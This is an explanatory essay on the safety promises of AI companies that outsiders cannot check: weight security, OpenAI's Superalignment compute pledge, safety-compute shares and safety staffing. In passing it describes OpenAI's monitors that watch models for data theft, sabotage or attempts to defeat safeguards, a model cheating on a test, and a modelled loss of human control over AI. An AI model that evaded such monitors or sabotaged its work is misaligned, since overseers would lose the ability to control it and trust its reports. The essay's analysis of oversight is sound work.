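# AI company promises that outsiders cannot check: weight security, safety resources and research agendas

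## What makes a promise impossible to check from outside

Companies that build advanced AI systems have publicly promised to guard their models against theft, to give staff and computing power to safety research, and to hold back from some kinds of development. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders can check some much more fully than others. In July 2023, seven companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model they released. Anyone can check this by looking for the report on the company's website when a model comes out. In the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far to research on controlling future AI systems. Outsiders could not check this pledge, because the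 chips sit in closed data centres and the records of what ran on them are private.

The companies that matter most here are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mainly have to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the company's safeguards. Most companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability.

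Computing power, or compute, is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour. The same chips can train new models, run safety experiments and answer customers' questions. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that the economist Li Gan (2026) quotes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

### Where the promises appear

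Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The eight commitments range from testing models before release to marking AI-generated images. On security, signatories promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. They also promised to advance AI safety research, but specified no amount. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reports obliges a company to publish evidence of what it has done. A company could therefore keep or break its promise on weight security without telling anyone.

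Where the commitments mention particular models, a scope clause in the July version limits coverage to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", using GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others for comparison. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. On a literal reading, a company that trailed the leaders had no covered model. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". That includes a trailing company's next big model but still excludes a smaller or cheaper one. Neither version specifies how to measure power. The promise on weights concerns unreleased models, whose test results only the company has, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the promise applies.

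The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced further promises from sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each signatory undertakes to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promises to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, to assign "sufficient resources" to the work and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot bring below those thresholds. These promises cover more models than the July 2023 text, since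 a model need only match the most advanced ones to count. But signatories may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit of releasing it, which in practice each company judges for itself.

Safety frameworks trace back in part to the British government, which encouraged companies to publish their safety policies ahead of its November 2023 summit, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Each company writes and interprets its own framework, and can rewrite it.

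Executives also make promises in blog posts and interviews. These have no counterparty, yet they can be the most precise. OpenAI's blog post included a figure for safety resources, which neither the White House text nor the Seoul text does, but the figure did not make the promise any easier to check.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts distinguish between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is *observable* if the other party to a promise can see it, and *verifiable* if that party can prove it to a third party, such as an auditor or a court.

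Suppose a company promises the head of its safety team a fifth of its chips. The head reads the code that runs on them and knows that a third of the jobs booked to the team are tuning a commercial product. The head can observe the breach but would have trouble proving it in court. A judge would see a log of jobs labeled "safety" and hear experts disagree about whether making a product follow instructions more reliably is safety research.

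Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes models in which both parties can see what their contract left out, but the owner of an asset still has the right to decide whatever the contract does not specify. In the same way, an AI company controls the chips and keeps the records, so it decides every question that its promise left open, including which jobs count as safety research.

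The public is in a worse position than the head of the safety team. It is the other party to most of these promises, insofar as anyone is, and it usually cannot observe the fact in the first place. (The reverse combination is possible as well. If a company lets in an auditor who publishes only a verdict, the fact becomes verifiable while staying out of the public's sight.)

### Four ways a promise can fail to bind

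A critic who calls a voluntary commitment worthless may have any of four faults in mind. Real promises often have several, so invented examples with one fault each make the faults easier to tell apart.

An example is the promise "No single employee can copy the weights of our unreleased models, and if one ever can, we will pay $50 million to charity." Outsiders cannot check this promise, even though its wording is clear and money is at stake, because they cannot see whether the controls exist. The payment therefore falls due only if the company reports itself.

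If a company promises that "Every quarter we will publish an appropriate account of our safety work", everybody can see whether it published something, but the wording is so vague that almost any document would do. The White House commitment on research is also vague, with companies agreeing to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score the signatories.

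A company can make a vague promise in good faith. Hart gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and needs pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, the mine may be entitled to deliver coal with a high ash content, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. Similarly, a company that promised "safety research" in 2023 could not know which experiments would matter three years later.

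A third invented promise is "We will post our safety test results on the day we release a model." The company releases a model on Monday and posts the results three weeks later. The promise was precise and everyone saw the breach, but the company faces no consequences because the promise carried no penalty. Something close to this happened after the British summit of November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, as Computer Weekly recounts in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute already knew what access it lacked. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry began by saying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

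If there is no penalty, a company can also change its promise instead of breaking it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several AI governance systems, gives Anthropic's revision of its safety framework as an example. The company made the change without consulting safety researchers, government bodies or the people it affected, and outside observers called it a significant weakening. Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided that the signatories explain the changes in public.

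The last fault, and the hardest to avoid when drafting a promise, is that failure does not show whether the company tried. A company might promise, "We will put our best people on detecting deception in AI models, and we aim to have a working method in three years." If three years pass without a method, the company may have tried hard and found the problem too difficult, or it may have moved its best people to a product after a month. In the simplest models of contract theory, the result an outsider sees is the sum of effort and luck, so a bad result could come from a lack of either.

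An outsider learns little from seeing a company fail. In a made-up example, a company that keeps this promise has a 30% chance of success, a company that breaks it has a 10% chance, and an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. After a failure, the observer should raise the probability that the promise was broken from 50% to about 56%, which is too small a change to justify an accusation.

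These faults need different remedies. Clearer wording fixes vagueness, and a law or contract can add a penalty, but neither lets outsiders see inside the company. If a company promises a result and misses it, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it broke the promise or had bad luck. Promising inputs (people, chips, hours) instead would address that problem, but outsiders cannot see whether the company supplied them.

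### What would count as proof

Even promises to supply resources such as compute or staff, which look like the easiest to prove, are hard to check from outside. For compute, the main problem is sorting safety research from capability research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Gan notes that this is harder than detecting and quantifying compute. Legitimate safety research can also advance capability. To prove it kept a compute promise, a company would need a log of every job with its GPU-hours, a total to divide by, and a rule for sorting safety jobs from the rest. The company holds all three, though a cloud provider that rents out the chips also has part of the count.

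Whether a company has kept a promise to spend a set share of its computing on safety can depend on which work it counts as safety. Imagine a company that uses 100 million GPU-hours in a year. Experiments that every researcher would call safety work take 12 million. Another 10 million go on making models follow instructions more reliably, which prevents some harm and also improves the product. The safety share is 12% without this second category and 22% with it, so the company can determine whether it has kept a promise of 20% by choosing what to count. Staff are easier to count, using payrolls and organisation charts, but people can still disagree about whether each person's work is for safety.

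A company that promises weight security is promising to keep its model weights protected at all times. Checking that promise would require lists of who can access the weights, logs of who did, and the results of attacks by hired testers, all covering the whole period. The company's security staff hold this evidence, perhaps along with an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence of security. Suppose a careful company has a 2% risk of theft each year and a careless one has a 10% risk. If an observer starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either, a year without a theft should make them only 52% confident that it is careful. Even this holds only if thefts become known, and a thief has strong reason to keep quiet.

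Companies also have a good reason to say little about security, since details can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this. Their scores for weight security are low, averaging 17%, but they measure what companies had published rather than how well they protected their weights.

The remaining promises are promises to abstain, in which a company commits not to do certain research or build certain systems. One leaked email can prove that a company broke such a promise, but proving that it kept the promise would take a full account of what all its chips and researchers were doing. The smaller the forbidden experiment, the more detailed that account would have to be. The company holds whatever records exist, and even its own managers may not know everything their teams have tried.

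Outsiders can only partly check the Seoul promise not to "develop or deploy" a model with intolerable risks. If a company released such a model to the public, people would at least know that it existed and could test it. They would probably not know if the company had developed one and kept it. They also would not see internal deployment, in which a company's own staff and systems use a model that it may never release.

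## Promises of computing power for safety research

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find out how people could keep control of a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), led the team. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, which it aimed to solve within the same four years.

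OpenAI's plan depended on compute because it wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a vast scale. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). His wording left out "secured to date", which makes a large difference to the size of the promise.

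### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A few days later, Fortune magazine published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which was based on about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reassessments, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

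The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of compute began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, the team may have lost its compute along with Sutskever, its strongest advocate, but if the sixth is right, OpenAI probably never set the compute aside.

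The sources were anonymous, in part because exit agreements put former employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had already complained under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

No figure was public until 2026, when The New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The hardware's age matters because older chips do less work per hour. Suppose new chips are three times as fast as old ones, and a team has 2% of a company's GPU-hours, all on old chips, while everyone else uses new ones. The team then has only about 0.7% of the company's computing power.

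The Superalignment team therefore very likely got far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because that depends on how much compute it had promised, to whom and by when.

### How much a fifth was

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

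The phrase "secured to date" makes this worse, because AI companies add chips so quickly that a fixed quantity soon becomes a small share of the total. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute and triples its fleet every year. Over four years it has 100, 300, 900 and then 2,700 units, for a total of 4,000 unit-years (one unit-year is one unit running for a year). The table shows how much the company would owe each year under four readings of the pledge.

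| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's fleet | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first fleet, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of the first fleet, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

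The most generous reading requires forty times as much compute as the least generous. The exact shares depend on the growth rate, which is made up. If the fleet doubled every year instead of tripling, 20 units a year would be about 5% of the total.

Tripling is close to what happened at OpenAI, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. (Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt, so the share of actual computing would be smaller still.)

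Many people probably understood the pledge as a fifth of each year's fleet, the first row of the table, but that reading conflicts with the words "secured to date". The most natural of the other readings seems to be that OpenAI would keep a fifth of its 2023 compute set aside for four years. On that reading, the team was due 20 units in its first year and got perhaps 1 or 2.

If the New Yorker's percentage refers to OpenAI's growing fleet, the gap is somewhat smaller. If that fleet had doubled since July 2023 to 200 units, 2% would be 4 units. That is still far below 20, but close to the 5 units a year required if the smaller amount is spread evenly. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to supply the full amount, so allocating 1% or 2% in the first year would not breach the promise.

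The wording allows this last reading, though it is hard to believe that OpenAI meant it in 2023. A company that planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would have had reason to tell the team, if only so the team could plan its experiments.

"Secured" is ambiguous too, because it could include chips that a company has ordered but not received. In the filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic reports that it gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before use. If the company in the example had already signed contracts for its second-year fleet of 300 units, a fifth of its secured compute would be 60 units, available from the second year on. The pledge would then come to 200 unit-years, or 5% of the total.

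### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, described the pledge as a commitment of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", again omitting the words "secured to date". The senators also asked what steps OpenAI was taking if it did plan to honour the pledge, or what percentage safety research got if it did not.

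OpenAI answered yes, NDTV reported. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter that the commitment ran over several years and had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. OpenAI did not give a figure for the compute used so far. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could affirm the pledge without revealing how much of it the company had delivered.

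The original announcement partly supports the claim that the pledge was never for a single team. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement opens by introducing the new team and, in the same sentence, dedicating the compute to "this effort". OpenAI also calls the team its "chief basic research bet". A fair reading is that other teams could use some of the compute but that Superalignment would get a large part of it. 1% or 2% of OpenAI's compute does not seem to fit that description, unless the other teams working on superintelligence got much more.

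OpenAI's letter also broadened the promise from superintelligence alignment to safety work in general, which contradicts the 2023 announcement. The announcement described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other problems. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping a fraudster belongs to that existing work. It is useful, but a company with a popular chatbot would have to run such filters anyway.

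The wider category could make the promise much easier to keep. Suppose OpenAI owed 20 units of computing power in a year and gave 3 to research on superintelligence and 17 to product safety. It would have kept the promise as the 2024 letter describes it but fallen 85% short of the one it announced in 2023.

On 1 August 2024, Altman restated the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon's letter had referred to resources that the company "had secured", but Altman's post did not. A reader could easily take the post to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI owned, which in the example is ten times as much as 20 units a year. The pledge therefore sounded larger than the original, while counting many more kinds of work.

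### What goes above and below the line

A company that reports the share of its computing power that goes to safety research chooses both what counts as safety research and what total to divide by. Together, these choices can change the reported share severalfold.

A company could truthfully publish several different figures for the share of its compute that goes to safety. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research and development and 50 to serve customers. Alignment research uses 3 units, filters against misuse use 4, and systems that monitor the company's own AI agents use 5. Alignment research is then 3% of all compute and 6% of R&D compute. All three kinds of safety work together make up 12% of all compute, or 36% of what the company had a year ago if its compute has tripled since then.

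In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents three measures that the company would like the public to have: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 and that AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

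The 6% is an estimate from a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. A single week may be unrepresentative, because a large training run can increase the computing power used for R&D while safety teams use the same amount as before. If safety work uses 6 units every week, its share is 6% when R&D uses 100 units and 10% when R&D uses 60.

This figure is also a share of R&D compute, so the share of all compute must be lower. Gan cites an estimate that Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on R&D in 2025. If the same proportion held in July 2026, safety work used about 3.6% of the company's compute.

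OpenAI had published a very different number a month earlier, after a security incident involving its agents and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the whole sequence of actions for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, it requires the monitoring for every use of tools.

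OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. If a company has 100 units of compute and the monitored models use 30 of them for inference, monitoring takes another 6 units, or 2 if they use 10.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* described this as "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring". Without its denominator, the figure looks like a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and someone who remembered the 2023 pledge might conclude that the company had kept it. The figure is no evidence that it had. Monitoring the models a company is training today is also quite different from research on controlling a future superintelligence.

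OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes more compute to safety than Anthropic. OpenAI's figure counts only monitoring, as a share of the inference that the company monitors. Anthropic's counts whatever its staff labelled as safety work, as a share of all R&D compute. Comparing them would require knowing how much of OpenAI's compute goes to monitored inference, how much goes to other safety work, and whether Anthropic's labels include its own monitoring.

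Monitoring costs also rise with the amount of risky activity, which makes them an odd measure of safety effort. A company that runs twice as many agents with access to tools will need about twice as much monitoring, so its safety spending rises along with the danger that spending is meant to control.

### How far outside estimates reach

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power an AI company uses. Epoch AI does this for R&D and for inference at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It estimates use instead of ownership because some of these developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies.

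A separate Epoch AI analysis divides company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, with no category for safety. It covers Anthropic and two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, since few others have released or leaked enough data. The Anthropic numbers come from reporting by the news site The Information, based partly on the company's own projections, and Epoch could not separate out staffing.

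Estimates of R&D compute are needed to calculate the share of it that goes to safety, but R&D's own share of total compute can change quickly. Gan collects estimates that R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety research had taken a constant 3% of all compute, its share of R&D compute would still have risen from 4% to 6%.

Outside estimates can also show how demanding a promise is. If a company puts half its compute into R&D, promising a fifth of all compute to safety research commits two fifths of the R&D compute. Researchers at the company would surely notice a transfer of that size, or its absence, as the Superalignment team did. An outsider would not, even with good figures for chips and electricity, because safety research and other R&D run on the same chips. Anthropic itself does not routinely keep accounts at this level, since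 it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing that Gan quotes.

### What a larger share might buy

Gan tries to work out what a company would achieve if it kept a promise to spend much more on safety research. The model covers a single company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, starting with 50%, 5% and 45%. Its compute doubles every six months, and over 18 months the company progresses from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

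The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan sets its probability at 75% for the starting shares, using a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan stresses that this figure is a judgment, not an estimate, and also runs the model with 25%.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the danger at each moment by *e*^(−*S*). At the starting share, *S* grows fast enough to halve the danger from a model of given ability about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns some things just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If *s* is the percentage of compute that goes to safety research, the speed of learning relative to the start is

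½ + ½√(*s*/5).

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Raising it to 14.8%, nearly three times the starting share, speeds up learning by 36%, and the danger then halves about every six months.

Gan uses 14.8% because it is the largest constant share that safety research can receive if customers are to lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The customers' share of compute falls from 45% to about 35%, and capability research continues at full speed. The probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57.7%. If the company concentrates the safety work at the beginning, with the same loss to customers, the probability drops to 51%. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and is back to 5% by halfway through the modelled gain in capability. Early knowledge is worth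 more because it reduces all later danger. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

These results depend heavily on how well safety research works, and there is little evidence about that. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the outset would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and acknowledges that this setting makes safety research productive. Under less favourable assumptions, safety research is weak, its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models, and it also speeds up capability research. The probability of catastrophe with a constant share at the same cost to customers is then 98%, or 99% if the danger continues after the 18 months.

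The model also assumes conditions that were missing in the Superalignment case: a regulator can observe how the company uses its compute and enforce the split, and the company has no aims of its own. If a real company reached 14.8% by relabelling jobs it was already running, its reported share would nearly triple, but the modelled risk would stay at 75%.

Gan's 5% starting share is a share of all compute, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute. Gan's model starts with 55% of all compute going to safety and capability research together, and 6% of that is 3.3% of the total. If Anthropic's week was typical and its labels match Gan's categories, the company used a smaller share of its compute for safety than the model's starting share.

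Gan mainly asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research becomes the better option once research uses more than 64% of a company's compute, whatever customers could do with the compute freed up later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that figure, the extra compute should come from capability research, but the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

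Others have called for large fixed shares without such a model. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D budgets go to safety and ethical use. If a company uses half its compute for R&D, a third of that would be about 17% of its total compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, focus on limiting capability research and having companies publish audited accounts of their compute. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20% and customers get 51%, which leaves 29% for everything else, including safety research.

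A cap on capability research avoids the need to define safety research, but it still needs a definition of capability research. A company subject to the cap gains by calling a borderline experiment anything except capability research, just as a company subject to a minimum for safety gains by calling it safety research.

### Whether a share of compute measures effort

All these percentages arguably measure the wrong thing, because some of the most useful safety work needs little compute. A researcher who spends a month reading what a model wrote before it cheated on a test may use less compute than a single training experiment. A company could double its safety staff and give them everything they asked for, yet barely change the share of its compute that goes to safety.

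The share of compute spent on safety can also fall while the effort grows. A company that doubles its safety compute from 10 units to 20 while its total compute grows from 100 to 300 will report a drop from 10% to 6.7%. A company that cares only about the percentage can raise it by running large, pointless experiments or by giving the safety team many hours on chips that nobody else wants.

Supporters of compute targets can reply that the alternatives are harder to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are physical objects that someone can count, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. No comparable test exists for how seriously a company takes its safety researchers. Compute also constrained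 the Superalignment team, which could not run some experiments it wanted to run.

The reply is convincing about total compute but much less so about the safety share, which still depends on what the company labels as safety research. A high share is weak evidence of effort because a company can inflate it in several ways. A low share is more informative, but only if the safety researchers wanted more compute than they got.

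Companies could publish directly relevant figures, such as how much compute their safety teams requested and received each quarter. These figures would not penalise research that needs little compute, since a team doing it would make few requests that could be refused. Managers could still discourage staff from asking. Even so, the refused requests in Kahn's account are better evidence of how OpenAI treated the pledge than the percentage is, because they don't depend on which of the four readings is right.

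## Promises about safety staff

AI companies have been even vaguer about safety staff than about compute. The 2023 White House commitments, which Google, Meta and Anthropic signed, mention only "empowering trust and safety teams", which deal with fraud, abuse and other misuse of a product. In the 2024 Seoul text, signatories including xAI promise only "sufficient resources". Neither document gives a number of people, so a company with only three safety researchers could claim to comply.

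OpenAI's Superalignment announcement was more concrete. "We are assembling a team of top machine learning researchers and engineers," OpenAI wrote, naming the two leaders and inviting applications. OpenAI gave a percentage for compute and a four-year deadline for the research, but did not say how large the team would be or how long it would last. Even a full list of members would not have shown how many people OpenAI had added to safety research, because some came from its existing alignment team.

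### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's teams are the best documented, because journalists and former employees have described almost every change. Dave Willner, the company's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments. By December OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed how dangerous the models were, and Superalignment continued its research on future systems.

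OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after about ten months. The company said that other research teams would take up the work, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). On that account, OpenAI started to break up the team before Sutskever and Leike resigned. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a Wired report that Gizmodo (2024) summarised. He left OpenAI within three months.

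Many of the researchers left too. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April, said that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his count and named eight researchers who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including Schulman. If all ten, counting Sutskever and Leike, were among Kokotajlo's 30, they account for most of the roughly 14 departures his figures imply, so his count is probably about right.

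This is still the count of one former employee, Kokotajlo, who left before most of the others did. The total depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety, and the 16 may leave out people OpenAI had hired since. It also excludes staff working on the safety of current products. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up", but he also said that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safety, but gave no other number.

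OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that some of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not specify what the rest of the team would do.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. The company disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left that summer. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's own description, which was about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy,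 and consistently aligned with human values". Seven people with so broad a task probably did not replace Superalignment, which ran machine learning experiments, although TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team its successor. Their transfer is therefore weak evidence about how much technical safety research OpenAI was doing.

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected many more people. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, TNW reported.

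In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run the team, a job it had advertised at $555,000 a year, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story. Scandinaro has since moved to research on AI systems that improve themselves.

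OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," said a spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. According to TNW, nobody disputes that the company divided the work by subject. The disagreement is over whether people under separate leaders are still a team. It should be easier to check whether a named team exists than to check most other facts about safety staff, but outsiders had only a newspaper's sources and the company's denial.

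### What a headcount leaves out

Outsiders can learn something about safety staff from the author lists of papers, professional profiles, job adverts and announced departures. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a database with staff numbers and a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job adverts. These sources are better at showing who used to do safety research than who does it now. A researcher who stops publishing may have moved to product work or be doing research too sensitive to publish.

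Job adverts are especially hard to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI's advert for a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training" had been open for 3.2 years and one for an alignment researcher for two years, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a small tracker of job boards. OpenAI might have been unable or unwilling to fill the posts, or it might have hired several people through each advert. Its other longest-running adverts included ones for data engineers and a power management specialist, so a long-running advert doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI neglects safety.

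Outsiders can more easily confirm that someone has left than find out why. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026 after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* notes that Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, so the departure apparently left nobody in the role. Outsiders learn much less about staffing when one person leaves a team of 50. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who saw that summer's executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, whereas Leike had left in 2024 over the company's priorities. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute the company's account of why.

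None of this shows how much of their time safety staff spend on safety. If a company has 40 safety researchers who each spend 30 hours a week on safety research, they do 1,200 hours a week in total. If their managers then ask each of them to spend 15 of those hours helping to prepare a product for launch, the total halves to 600. The team still has the same name, and the payroll still lists 40 people. The researchers would eventually publish less, but papers describe work that is already finished, so outsiders might not notice for a year.

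Safety researchers can also become less effective even if they spend just as many hours on safety work. They may have to wait months for access to the newest model, or their managers may refuse them compute, as happened to the Superalignment team. Authority matters at least as much when a model is close to release. Four people who can delay the launch may do more for safety than 40 who can only write a memo. Outsiders usually can't see what safety staff wrote or how the company made its decision.

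### Published figures

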